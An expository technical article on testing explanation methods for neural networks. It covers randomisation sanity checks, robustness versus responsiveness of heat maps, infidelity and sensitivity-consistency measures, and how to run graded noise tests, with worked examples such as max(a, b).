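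A pass-or-fail test needs a threshold, which the 2018 paper did not set. Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, proposed one based on how people judge the similarity of images. They count a method as sensitive to a layer if randomising that layer brings SSIM below 0.99, and a method must be sensitive to every layer to pass. This threshold is very lenient, since people in the underlying study still rated the similarity of images with an SSIM between 0.95 and 0.99 as "good".

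### The repairs of 2024

Hedström, Weber and colleagues proposed two new versions of the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). One of these, Smooth MPRT, deals with noisy maps by averaging explanations over 50 noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does. It then compares the trained network's average with that of each partly randomised network. The team also randomised the network from the bottom up, so that intact lower layers could not keep passing on learned features.

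Averaging made the maps from gradient methods look much more similar before and after randomisation, so their scores got worse. Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. Noise had therefore been giving gradient methods an advantage, but the gap between the best and worst methods shrank only a little after averaging, from about 0.38 to 0.34 in SSIM on one ImageNet network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

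Efficient MPRT does without similarity measures. It assumes that the explanation of a fully random network should be more disordered than the explanation of a trained one, and it measures the increase:

score = (H(random) − H(trained)) / H(trained).

H is the entropy of a histogram of the attributions, which is low when most attributions fall in the same range and high when they are spread evenly. Suppose the histogram has four ranges. For the trained network, 70% of the pixels fall in one range and 10% in each of the others, which gives an entropy of 0.94. For the random network, each range has 25% of the pixels and the entropy is 1.39. The score is the relative increase in entropy, which is about 0.47. A random explainer produces attributions with the same entropy for both networks, so it scores about zero.

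The rankings changed considerably. Guided Backpropagation moved above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. Random maps ranked lower than they had under the original test, although in some settings they still beat LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad by small margins. No method was consistently best. The new versions generally, but not always, scored higher than the original on a separate reliability check. For four methods on one ImageNet network, the original test scored 0.637 out of 1, Smooth MPRT 0.688 and Efficient MPRT 0.630.

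Efficient MPRT also introduces a weakness, because its histogram records how many pixels have each attribution value but not where they are. If randomising the network moved the highlighted area from the left half of the image to the right half, the entropy would stay the same and the score would be zero, even though the explanation had changed completely.

Hedström and colleagues found that the explanations from every method they tested changed at least somewhat under randomisation, so all the methods pass the yes-or-no version of the test that Binder and colleagues recommend. That version can still identify a method like Eigen-CAM, whose maps did not change in the brain-scan test, but it cannot help people choose among the methods that pass.

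The original test is still in use. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) introduces Ra-NEM, which trains a second network to produce the heat maps, and reports an MPRT score of 0.051, close to the ideal of zero. The paper concludes that the maps depend on how the model works and not on a shortcut such as outlining the object. A low similarity score cannot establish this alone, because random maps also get one. Ra-NEM was also the most robust method in the study under input noise, which rules out maps that are drawn at random each time. But a method that drew one random picture for each model and returned it for every input would pass both tests.

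Random networks have also become a control for other kinds of explanation. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used them to test sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into many features that people can try to interpret. In many settings, features from random networks got interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained networks. A high score therefore does not show that the features are part of what the model learned.

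### Heavy corruption of the input

The case for responsiveness is weaker when the model stays the same and only the input changes. Suppose a network tells cats from dogs by how pointed the ears are, measured as p on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score for "cat" is p, and its score for "dog" is 1 − p. In a clear photograph of a cat, p is 0.9 and the network predicts "cat". Blurring the photograph makes the ears look rounder, so p falls to 0.3 and the network predicts "dog".

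Both predictions depend only on the ears, so a correct heat map highlights the ears both times. This map would fail a test that requires a different map whenever the predicted class changes, and a method could pass only by highlighting something the network had not used. The network's reading of the ears has changed, but a map of locations cannot show that. Signed attributions show part of the change, since raising p by 0.1 raises the score for "cat" by 0.1 and lowers the score for "dog" by 0.1.

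The same problem arises when someone asks for an explanation of a different class. If a picture shows a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" should differ, but if it shows only a cat, the evidence for "cat" and the evidence against "dog" may be in the same place.

Heavy corruption may also miss the evidence a model uses. If a network recognises a cat by its face, replacing the whole room behind the cat with static would change most of the pixels but not the correct map. People cannot reliably tell which parts of a picture are safe to corrupt. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) describes an explanation that highlights the cat when the model relied on the litter box. That model would lose nearly all of its evidence if static covered the litter box, but very little if it covered the cat.

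Some researchers even treat an unchanged map under heavy noise as a strength. *Interpreting CNN Predictions using Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) tests heat maps on images with increasing salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels fully black or white. One version of its method kept highlighting parts of the object, which the paper counts as resistance to noise. Another version began to highlight noisy pixels in the background, which the paper counts as an error. That would be an error if the network ignored those pixels, but if the network was reacting to them, the second version was more accurate.

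An image of pure noise has no object to highlight, but a classifier still scores every class and predicts the highest. That prediction has causes, so it can have a correct explanation, even if the map looks like scattered dots. For the linear model f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂, the gradient is (3, 1) at every input, including pure noise. A method that always returned (3, 1) would be a constant explainer for this model, but it would correctly describe how the output responds to each feature. Multiplying each weight by its input gives a different explanation for every input. These explanations are also correct, but they describe how much each feature contributed to a particular output.

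The scale of the attributions also matters. Integrated Gradients attributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score. If pure noise scores about the same as a black baseline image, its positive and negative attributions should nearly cancel out. Software usually stretches each map to the full range of brightness, so a map of very small attributions can look as vivid as a map of large ones. Because pure noise is unlike anything in the training data, a correct explanation of it may reveal little about how the network treats ordinary photographs.

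### When an explanation should change

Given these cases, the requirement should be that an explanation changes when the model changes which evidence it uses or how it uses it, as long as that kind of explanation can express the difference. The explanation need not change just because the input does. A change in the predicted class is a sign that the model may be using the evidence differently, but as the ears example shows, an unchanged heat map may still be correct.

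The evidence a network uses can also change while the predicted class stays the same. If someone blurs a cat's face, the network may use the litter box instead and still predict "cat". The heat map should then move to the box, even though this would fail a robustness test that only checks the predicted class.

The requirement is much stronger for random weights, because randomising a whole network almost always changes how it uses its input. But an image with a single object can still produce similar maps, and randomising one layer may have little effect. *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (Tan, 2025) presents a method that allows for layers and neurons that make little difference. It disables random groups of weights, records how much the prediction and the explanation change each time, and checks whether the same groups affect both most. The method does not penalise an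 explanation for staying the same when the disabled weights had no effect on the prediction.

Tan's measure still uses changes in the prediction as a stand-in for changes in the evidence. Researchers can avoid this by training networks on tasks that require different evidence from the same image. Yona and Greenfeld added rectangles and circles to images of handwritten digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. Maps from both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

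Good results on that easy case may not carry over to harder ones. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) tested ten leading methods on artificial images designed so that the researchers knew what each network relied on, such as two boxes that together identified a letter. The methods did reasonably well on average when the network followed a simple rule, with some failures. They did clearly worse as the rules became more complex.

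## Whether an explanation should change only as much as the model does

The main objection to robustness tests is that some models are unstable. If a model treats two nearly identical inputs differently, correct explanations of its predictions will differ as well. A method that returns the same explanation for both hides this difference, which the user may need to know about.

Suppose a bank's model judges applicants who earn under £30,000 a year by their credit history and everyone else by their debts. Two applicants both have poor credit histories and large debts, and the model refuses both. The correct main reason is credit history for the one who earns £29,990 and debt for the one who earns £30,010. An explanation method that gave these correct reasons would fail a robustness test badly. A method that blended the two reasons would score better, but it would give each applicant one reason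 that played no part in the decision.

Yeh and colleagues raise this objection to their own attempt to make explanations less sensitive. They also point out that many methods measure the slope of the model's output, which can change much faster than the output itself. Smoothing such an explanation might make it less accurate and push it towards a useless constant.

### A model that returns the larger of two numbers

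The problem appears in a model as small as f(a, b) = max(a, b). When a is larger, the output equals a, so the gradient is (1, 0). When b is larger, the gradient is (0, 1).

When the input moves from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00), the output stays at 1.00, but the gradient flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The inputs are 0.01 · √2 apart and the gradients are √2 apart, so the ratio in the local Lipschitz estimate is 100. For the closer pair (1.0000, 0.9999) and (0.9999, 1.0000), the ratio is 10,000. Computing relative output stability would require dividing by zero, because the output does not change.

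Both gradients are correct. At the first point, a tiny increase in a raises the output and a tiny increase in b leaves it unchanged, and at the second point the reverse is true. The model is also stable, since its output never changes by more than the larger of the changes in a and b. A rule that required a stable explanation wherever the output was stable would reject a correct explanation here.

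Real networks contain many switches like this one. The function max(a, b) equals b + ReLU(a − b), so a single ReLU neuron is enough to build the example.

### Curvature and retraining

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, explain this kind of instability by the curvature of the model. Imagine walking from the original input to the altered one and watching the gradient change on the way. Its rate of change depends on the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which records how the slope for each feature changes as each feature moves. If the size of the Hessian never exceeds H* and the path has length L, then

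‖E(x + d) − E(x)‖ ≤ H* · L.

This extends Bhusal and colleagues' one-layer bound to any network with smooth enough outputs. For max(a, b), the Hessian is zero except on the line a = b, where the slope jumps and no finite H* exists.

Dombrowski and colleagues then prove that the Hessian of a network is limited by the size of its weights and by how sharply its activation functions bend. They propose three changes to training:

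- Weight decay, a standard technique that keeps the weights small.
- Replacing ReLU with Softplus, (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βz)), a rounded version whose second derivative is at most β/4. A smaller β gives a gentler bend.
- Adding the squared size of the Hessian to the quantity that training minimises. Computing the whole Hessian is too slow for large images, so the team estimates its size from the slope of the gradient in random directions.

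In the max example, using Softplus with β = 10 changes the gradient to about (0.525, 0.475) at (1.00, 0.99) and about (0.475, 0.525) at (0.99, 1.00). The Lipschitz ratio falls from 100 to about 5.

The team tested the three changes together on CIFAR-10, using random noise that reduced the network's accuracy only slightly. For plain gradients, the average correlation between the heat maps before and after adding noise rose from 0.32 with an ordinary network to 0.73 with the retrained one. For Integrated Gradients, it rose from 0.53 to 0.82. Moderate weight decay also improved the network's accuracy, but strong weight decay reduced it drastically. A very small β or a heavy penalty on the Hessian also reduced accuracy.

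With the ordinary network, the most robust methods were layer-wise relevance propagation (0.91) and Guided Backpropagation (0.78). Guided Backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation had done badly in tests with randomised weights, so some of their robustness may come from depending less on the model.

Yeh and colleagues used a different method, adversarial training, to retrain a network and report that its explanations became both more robust and more faithful. On handwritten digits, infidelity fell from 2.42 to 0.36 for gradients multiplied by the input, and from 1.78 to 0.21 for Integrated Gradients. Part of this improvement may be due to scale. Infidelity is measured in squared units of the model's score, so a network whose scores move half as much has a quarter of the infidelity even if its explanations are no better. The sensitivity figures are also hard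 to trust. The ordinary network's gradient explanations have a max-sensitivity of 2.32, but Yeh and colleagues say they scaled every explanation to length 1, which means no two explanations can be more than 2 apart.

Retraining is useful to a developer who can choose which network to deploy, but not to an auditor who has to explain the network a bank already uses. It also doesn't answer the original objection, because the retrained network is a different model. With Softplus, the max example returns 1.064 at both points instead of 1.00.

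### Averaging the explanation

Averaging explanations over nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does, does not change the model. When the explanations are gradients, however, their average over random noise equals the gradient of the model's average output over the same noise, so a SmoothGrad map is an exact explanation of a blurred version of the model.

In the max example, averaging the gradient over a square that extends 0.2 in every direction gives (0.525, 0.475) at the first point and (0.475, 0.525) at the second, the same figures as Softplus. Whether this is better than the plain gradient depends on what people want to predict, for example how the output at (1.00, 0.99) would respond if one feature changed by 0.5.

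| Change to the input | Actual change in output | Predicted by the gradient | Predicted by the averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| a rises by 0.5 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.26 |
| a falls by 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.50 | −0.26 |
| b rises by 0.5 | +0.49 | 0 | +0.24 |
| b falls by 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.24 |

The mean squared error is 0.120 for the gradient and 0.060 for the averaged gradient, so averaging halves the infidelity. But if the changes are only 0.001, the gradient predicts all four outcomes exactly, while the averaged gradient is off each time by nearly half the size of the change.

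Yeh and colleagues give an example that suits averaging better. In their function, short stretches where only a affects the output alternate with short stretches where only b does. At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that b is irrelevant, yet raising b to 15.9 raises the output to 18. Averaged over a very large area, the gradient is close to (0.5, 0.5), which describes the overall trend well. But the same averaging would also give roughly (0.5, 0.5) for max(a, b) at (3, 1), where b has no effect until it passes 3.

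They also prove that averaging can improve robustness and faithfulness together. An averaged explanation's max-sensitivity cannot exceed the weighted average of the original method's max-sensitivity at nearby points. Its infidelity cannot exceed the weighted average of the original infidelity at those points multiplied by

C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁).

C₁ is small when the model's responses to perturbations differ little between neighbouring inputs, relative to the size of the explanation's errors. C₂ is small when the errors at neighbouring inputs have opposite signs and cancel out. The theorem allows C₁ to be as high as 1/√2, or about 0.71, but the multiplier is positive only when C₁ is below 0.25. The guarantee therefore covers fewer cases than the paper states.

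For the experiments, the team averaged each explanation over 200 noisy copies and reported the mean over 50 images.

| Images and method | Max-sensitivity before and after averaging | Infidelity before and after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, gradient | 0.86, 0.23 | 4.12, 1.84 |
| Handwritten digits, Integrated Gradients | 0.77, 0.22 | 2.75, 1.52 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient × input | 1.15, 1.15 | 15.99, 13.94 |
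| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 1.08, 0.90 | 16.03, 15.90 |
| ImageNet, gradient × input | 1.16, 0.59 | 0.25, 0.24 |
| ImageNet, Integrated Gradients | 0.93, 0.48 | 0.24, 0.23 |

Averaging clearly reduced both sensitivity and infidelity for handwritten digits. On ImageNet, it roughly halved sensitivity but barely changed infidelity. None of these results shows the loss of faithfulness from averaging that we would expect if the objection were right.

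The predicted trade-off did appear when the team averaged over wider areas. As they increased the radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on handwritten digits, sensitivity fell throughout, while infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. Finding the right amount of averaging therefore requires measuring infidelity, since choosing by sensitivity alone would always lead to more averaging.

Comparisons between methods also suggest that the two goals can conflict. In Yeh and colleagues' ImageNet test, the most faithful explanation was one they had optimised to predict the effect of removing square patches. Its infidelity was only 0.04, but its max-sensitivity was 1.33, the worst in the test. In Pereira and colleagues' tabular benchmark, LIME had high robustness but low faithfulness. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the test with different radii, because the methods differ in many ways besides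 smoothness.

### Measuring the explanation against the model

A test could require an explanation to change when the model does, by a corresponding amount, rather than requiring only small changes. Yeh and colleagues give this some support by proving that if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model around some input, its infidelity must be high at that input or somewhere nearby. On this view, a high sensitivity score is a fault only if it is out of proportion to the model's sensitivity.

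In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) propose that an explanation method should mirror the model's sensitivity to transformations of the input, a requirement they call input invariance. In the simplest case, a transformation that has no effect on the model should have no effect on the explanation.

They tested this with two networks that do the same thing. The first reads handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. The second reads the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so the values run from −1 to 0. To cancel out the shift, the team changed the biases, the constants that the neurons in the first layer add to their inputs:

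b₂ = b₁ − w · m,

where w holds a neuron's weights and m is the shift. Every neuron then computes the same value in both networks, and both classify 98.3% of digits correctly.

Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation gave identical heat maps for the two networks, but gradients multiplied by the input gave different ones because the networks code the same image with different numbers. Suppose the image is a single pixel, the first network is f₁(x) = 2x, and the second is f₂(x) = 2x + 2. A pixel of 0.75 in the first coding is −0.25 in the second, and both networks output 1.5. The gradient is 2 in both, but multiplying it by the input gives 1.5 for the first network and −0.5 for the second.

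Integrated Gradients passed when the baseline image was black in both codings and failed when it was all zeros. When the team replaced the constant shift with a checkerboard pattern, Integrated Gradients failed with every baseline they tried. The checkerboard appeared in the heat map even though it had no effect on the prediction. SmoothGrad did not help, because averaging heat maps from a method that fails this test produces heat maps that also fail it.

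The failures of Integrated Gradients are fairly easy to fix. A baseline of zeros is black in the first coding and white in the second, so the method was comparing the digit with a different picture each time. Shifting the baseline along with the input keeps the difference between them the same, and so the explanation stays the same. This works for the checkerboard too. The test is still useful, because software that changes how pixels are coded might not adjust the baseline.

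Infidelity covers changes that affect the model, which input invariance does not cover. It compares the score changes that an attribution predicts with the model's actual score changes. Yeh and colleagues averaged the squared error over 1,000 random perturbations per input.

Finding the attribution with the lowest infidelity amounts to a linear regression of the score changes on the perturbations. The answer depends on which perturbations researchers choose:

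- For tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best attribution approaches the gradient.
- For setting one feature at a time to zero, it is equivalent to occlusion.
- For replacing groups of features with particular probabilities, it is equivalent to the Shapley values behind SHAP.

So these methods disagree partly because each best answers a different question, and a method can look good or bad depending on which perturbations a study uses. In Yeh and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, which removed square patches, the attribution optimised for that task had an infidelity of 2.27, against 5.78 for SHAP and about 16 for Integrated Gradients.

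A good infidelity score also requires some responsiveness, since an attribution that never changed could not predict the behaviour of a model that did. Yeh and colleagues tested responsiveness by randomising the last layer of an ImageNet network and comparing the old and new heat maps. When they ignored the signs of the attributions, the rank correlation between the maps was 0.28 for the optimised attribution and between 0.57 and 0.62 for gradients, Integrated Gradients and their smoothed versions. When they included the signs, all the correlations were below 0.2.

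Tan compares the changes more directly. Sensitivity consistency measures whether the features that most affect the prediction also most affect the explanation. The version for inputs works as follows:

1. Divide the image into 15 to 20 patches and make 5,000 copies, each with a random selection of patches blanked out.
2. For each copy, record the change in the model's confidence, ΔP, and the rank correlation between the new heat map and the original.
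3. Give every patch two totals, counting only the copies in which it is visible. One adds up 1 − ΔP and the other adds up the correlations between heat maps.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of totals.

A score of 1 means that the patches have the same order of importance in the explanation as they do for the prediction. On handwritten digits, all six methods except Grad-CAM averaged above 0.6. Scores were much lower on CIFAR-10. Layer-wise relevance propagation fell from 0.609 to −0.012, no better than random explanations, and Grad-CAM scored 0.052. DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline input, scored highest at 0.351.

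The version that disables groups of weights instead of patches gave still lower scores. Even on handwritten digits, the highest score was 0.32, for Integrated Gradients.

The order changed again on ImageNet with a larger network, where Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM did well and DeepLift did badly. A score therefore reflects a method's fit with a particular network more than its general quality. Tan also asked 21 people to rate the ImageNet explanations, and their ratings broadly agreed with the scores. But people can only judge whether an explanation looks convincing, so their ratings are evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

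The published procedure may also be flawed, because it uses the same random copies for both totals and doesn't correct for how many copies each patch is visible in. Both totals would tend to be higher for a patch that happened to be visible in more copies. A constant explainer, whose heat maps always correlate perfectly, could therefore score somewhat above zero. Tan's random baseline would not reveal this, because the correlations between random heat maps average about zero.

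Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025) propose a more general criterion, Generalised Explanation Faithfulness (GEF), in *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*. GEF combines existing perturbation tests into a single measure of how well an explanation aligns with its model, and it requires no threshold. They argue that earlier tests overlook the geometry of the model and of the explanations. A network is more sensitive to some input changes than to others, so two changes of equal size in pixels may affect it very differently. GEF accounts for this with differential geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces.

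The team compared methods on text, images and tables. The methods included local linear approximations, pictures of what a network has learned to detect, sparse autoencoders and explanations written by language models. Infidelity cannot score most of these because it requires an attribution that can be multiplied by a perturbation.

### Whether the output is the right thing to track

The max example is difficult for any rule that ties changes in the explanation to changes in the output. Between (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) the output does not change, so the rule would require the explanation to stay the same. A constant explainer would pass, but the gradient would fail because it switches from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The rule also fails in the opposite direction, since the output rises by 2 between (3, 1) and (5, 1) but the gradient is correctly (1, 0) at both points.

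Sensitivity consistency gives the gradient a higher score because it compares rankings rather than amounts. At (1.00, 0.99), blanking out b changes neither the output nor the gradient. Blanking out a lowers the output by only 0.01 but reverses the gradient. Blanking out a therefore changes both more than blanking out b does, so the rankings match and the gradient gets a perfect score of 1, however much the two effects of blanking out a differ in size.

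The attribution that scores best on infidelity depends on the size of the perturbations. For perturbations of 0.001 to one feature at a time, the best attribution is the gradient, which flips from (1, 0) at the first point to (0, 1) at the second. For perturbations of 0.5, the best attribution changes only from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51).

Both answers are correct, but for changes of different sizes. At both points, raising either feature by 0.5 raises the output by about 0.5, and lowering either by 0.5 hardly changes it. The model behaves almost identically at the two points for changes of that size, so the explanation should be almost identical too. For tiny changes, the model behaves quite differently at the two points, so the explanation should flip.

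This suggests that researchers should compare how the output would respond to further changes from each of the two inputs, not just the outputs themselves. Subhash and colleagues draw a related distinction between explanations that match the model's output at one input and explanations that match how the output changes around it. Many explanations can match the output at a single input. At (1.00, 0.99), "the output equals a" gives the right value, and so does "the output equals the average of a and b, plus 0.005".

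*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only with respect to a stated set of interventions, whose effects it must predict to within a stated tolerance. On this definition, gradient methods fail because the slope at a point does not match the larger changes people have in mind. Methods that remove parts of the input fail because the altered inputs are unlike the training data. The paper's solution for masked text is to train the model on it as well.

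Someone still has to choose the interventions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common measures, infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency keeps only the features that an explanation selects, and comprehensiveness deletes them. Suppose a model computes max(a, b) with a = 1.00 and b = 0.99, an explanation selects a, and deleting a feature means setting it to zero. Keeping only a leaves the output at 1.00, so a is completely sufficient. Deleting a lowers the output only to 0.99, so a is almost unnecessary.

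Shanklin and colleagues argue that such measures test different claims about the model, and that the setting has to justify the choice between them. For a rejected loan applicant, the relevant changes might be those they could realistically make to their finances. An engineer worried about rounding errors would care about much smaller changes, and may need an explanation that flips between neighbouring inputs.

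Choosing the right size of change does not always produce a good explanation. For changes of 0.5, even the best attribution for the max example is off by about 0.245 on every prediction. No pair of numbers describes the model well at that scale, but the sentence "the output is whichever number is larger" describes it perfectly. Making the attribution more or less stable would not solve this, because an attribution can only describe a sum of separate effects.

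Measures based on outputs also cannot detect differences in how a network computes them. The function max(a, b) can be computed as b + ReLU(a − b) or as a + ReLU(b − a). At (1.00, 0.99), the ReLU neuron is active in the first version and inactive in the second, but the outputs and gradients are the same. Some researchers think the explanations should be the same too. Kindermans and colleagues describe an existing requirement, implementation invariance, under which networks that always give the same outputs must get the same attributions. This requirement is reasonable if the explanation is meant to describe what the model would do with other inputs. If it is meant to describe the computation inside the network, two explanations may need to differ even when every output is the same.

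## How a graded noise test is run

A graded noise test uses a series of noise levels, from noise that hardly affects the prediction to noise that overturns it, so one experiment tests both robustness and responsiveness. A single level can make a bad explanation method look good, because a constant explainer scores perfectly under very weak noise and a random explainer seems responsive under very strong noise.

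### The procedure

1. Choose a type of noise, such as blur or random changes in brightness, and a ladder of levels that starts at zero.
2. Run the model on each original input. Record the predicted class, its score and the explanation.
3. At each level, add noise to the input, run the model again and record the same three things.
4. Calculate how similar each new explanation is to the original.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with fresh random noise.
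6. Plot the average similarity against the noise level, and plot the share of unchanged predictions on the same chart.

The zero level is worth including because it measures how much methods that draw random samples, such as LIME and SmoothGrad, vary between runs. A method that scores 0.7 without noise cannot be expected to score 0.9 on a noisy copy.

Repetition matters because one random draw may happen to hit, or miss, the part of the input that the model uses. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, made 20 noisy copies of each customer record they tested. If the scores of single copies have a standard deviation of 0.10, the average of 20 has a standard error of about 0.02. Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*, ran their whole experiment 50 times and plotted the range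 that held the middle 80% of the results. (They added noise to the training data instead of the inputs they explained, but repetition helps in the same way.)

It also helps to build each noise level on the one below, because otherwise part of the difference between two levels is due to chance. *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty* (2024), a study of text classifiers, raises the noise level by altering more of the words in a text, and the words altered at a low level stay altered at higher ones. For images, researchers can do the same by drawing one random pattern and scaling it up.

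Researchers must also decide which class to explain when noise changes the model's prediction, for example from "cat" to "dog". An explanation of "dog" may differ from the original because it concerns a different class, even if the model processes the image much as before. Explaining "cat" both times isolates the effect of the noise, but the model no longer predicts that class. The choice hardly matters at low noise levels, where few predictions change, but it can determine the result at high ones.

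### The curve to look for

With a good method, similarity should stay close to its value at zero noise while the model keeps using the same evidence, and should fall as the noise makes the model use its evidence differently. The curve averaged over images seldom drops sharply, because images lose their original prediction at different noise levels.

The following numbers are invented results for a good method tested on 1,000 photographs. Similarity is 1 for identical heat maps and about 0 for unrelated ones.

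| Noise level | Images that keep their predicted class | Similarity if the class holds | Similarity if the class changes | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | none | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| 0.02 | 96% | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 80% | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| 0.10 | 45% | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 10% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

A constant explainer would score 1.00 in every row, and a random explainer would score about 0 in every row, including the first.

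The average alone can hide a bad method. At level 0.10 the average is 0.45 × 0.78 + 0.55 × 0.27, or 0.50. Another method could score 0.50 whether or not the class changed, and so have the same average even though its maps carry no information about whether the model changed its answer. The split columns show this difference if enough images fall on each side. At level 0.01 only ten images change class, so the 0.45 in that row would need many more images or draws to be reliable.

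The column of changed predictions has no correct value, because a correct map can stay the same when the prediction changes, as in the cat's ears example.

Dombrowski and colleagues published a curve of this kind in 2020. They added Gaussian noise (random changes drawn from a bell curve) to all 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, and expressed the noise's standard deviation as a share ν of the full range of pixel values. Between ν = 0.005 and ν = 0.025 (roughly 1 to 6 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255), accuracy fell only mildly, but the correlation between the heat maps before and after the noise dropped significantly.

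This partly reflects poor robustness, since the retrained networks described earlier kept much higher correlations under noise in that range. But accuracy can stay flat while the scores that determine it shift a lot, whereas the correlation changes with every small change in the map. Plotting the change in the predicted class's score would make the comparison fairer.

### Levels set by the strength of the noise

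Most studies define their levels by how much they change the input. Sarkar and colleagues used low, medium and high settings for most of their noise types, including these four:

| Noise | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (variance) | 0.0005 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Gaussian blur (width) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Motion blur (length in pixels) | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| JPEG compression (quality) | 80 | 50 | 10 |

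The "low" and "high" settings differ greatly in strength from row to row. Motion blur one pixel long leaves the picture unchanged, so a method that seems robust to low motion blur has not been tested on any blur. If the width of the Gaussian blur is in pixels, as it is in most image software, the low setting also has no visible effect, and the high setting still leaves each pixel with about 60% of its own value. JPEG compression at a quality of 10 does obvious damage.

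Standard benchmarks reduce this problem by grading many corruptions on a shared severity scale. CIFAR-100-C, for instance, has 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and weather effects, at severities from 1 to 5. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) used it to test explanations made of concepts. A concept bottleneck model first predicts which named concepts an image contains, such as "fins" or "a pond", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. The active concepts serve as the explanation. The paper's version places the concepts in a curved space where specific ones like "dog" fall within the region for general ones like "animal".

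For each corrupted image, the team calculated overlap by dividing the number of concepts active both before and after the corruption by the number active at either time. At severity 1, an existing bottleneck model's overlap fell as low as 0.3 under noise, while the new version averaged about 0.3 higher across the corruptions. At severity 5, the new version stayed above 0.7 and was about 0.35 higher than the existing model throughout.

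At severity 1 this is good evidence of robustness, especially as the team made sure that both models had about the same number of active concepts. At severity 5 it is harder to interpret, because many predictions have probably changed by then, given that the team describes severity 3 as the tipping point for accuracy. The class depends only on the concepts, so a changed prediction means that some concepts became stronger or weaker. The overlap may not show this, because concepts can change in strength while the set of active concepts stays almost the same. The team could check by measuring the overlap separately for images that kept their prediction and images that did not.

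For tables of data, Văduva and colleagues made the noise proportional to each value. The standard deviation is ε times the value itself, with ε set to 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10, to imitate rounding and reporting errors in business records. Their score, the Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES), is

CIES = 1 − (average weighted change in the explanation) / (weighted size of the original explanation),

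with a minimum of 0. A feature ranked r in the original explanation gets a weight proportional to 1/r, so with 20 features the top five carry 63.5% of the weight.

Văduva and colleagues prove a lower bound on this score. If the explanation changes by at most L for each unit of distance the input moves, then

CIES ≥ 1 − αε,

where α is larger when L is larger. The guaranteed minimum falls in a straight line as the noise grows. If α is 4, for example, the score must be at least 0.96 at 1% noise and 0.60 at 10%.

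The measured scores did not fall in a straight line, although the paper calls the decline approximately linear. For a customer churn model built with LightGBM, a boosted decision tree method, CIES was 0.882 at 1% noise, 0.797 at 5% and 0.761 at 10%. The score with no noise is 1, so about half of the loss at 10% had already occurred by 1%. XGBoost, another boosted tree method, showed the same pattern. This is probably because decision trees split each column at fixed thresholds, and a feature's attribution can jump as soon as its value crosses one. No finite L covers such a jump, so the bound gives no guarantee there. The ladder should also have included more levels below 1%, where the scores were falling fastest.

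The published algorithm rescales the columns before adding noise, so a bank or a phone company may misread the noise percentages. If the rescaling sets each column's average to zero, as a common method does, then 3% noise means 3% of a customer's distance from the average. An unusual phone bill would then get much more noise than a nearly average one, which would get almost none.

In text, the noise level is usually the share of words altered. The study of text classifiers compared seven kinds of noise, including keyboard typos, synonyms, digits in place of letters, and a token that masks the whole word. It measured the correlation between word attributions before and after the change. Synonyms and typos had the smallest effects on accuracy, and masking usually had the largest. Synonyms also changed the attributions relatively little, while replacing letters with digits changed them more.

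Synonym replacement looks gentler than it is because it can change only a small share of the words. The team could find valid synonyms for only about 16% of the words in one dataset and 18% in another, so a text with every possible synonym swapped may have fewer altered words than a text at a low level of masking.

### Levels set by the effect on the prediction

These mismatches disappear if researchers define noise levels by their effect on the model. They can increase each kind of noise until the predicted class's score has fallen by, say, 10%, then 30%, then 60%, and compare the explanations at those points. Blur and typos then need no common unit, and images whose scores fall more easily get less noise.

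Results from the text study suggest that this would make different kinds of noise easier to compare. The changes that reduced a model's accuracy most generally also changed its attributions most. The team therefore argues that an unstable explanation can be a useful warning about the model, though researchers usually count it against the explanation method.

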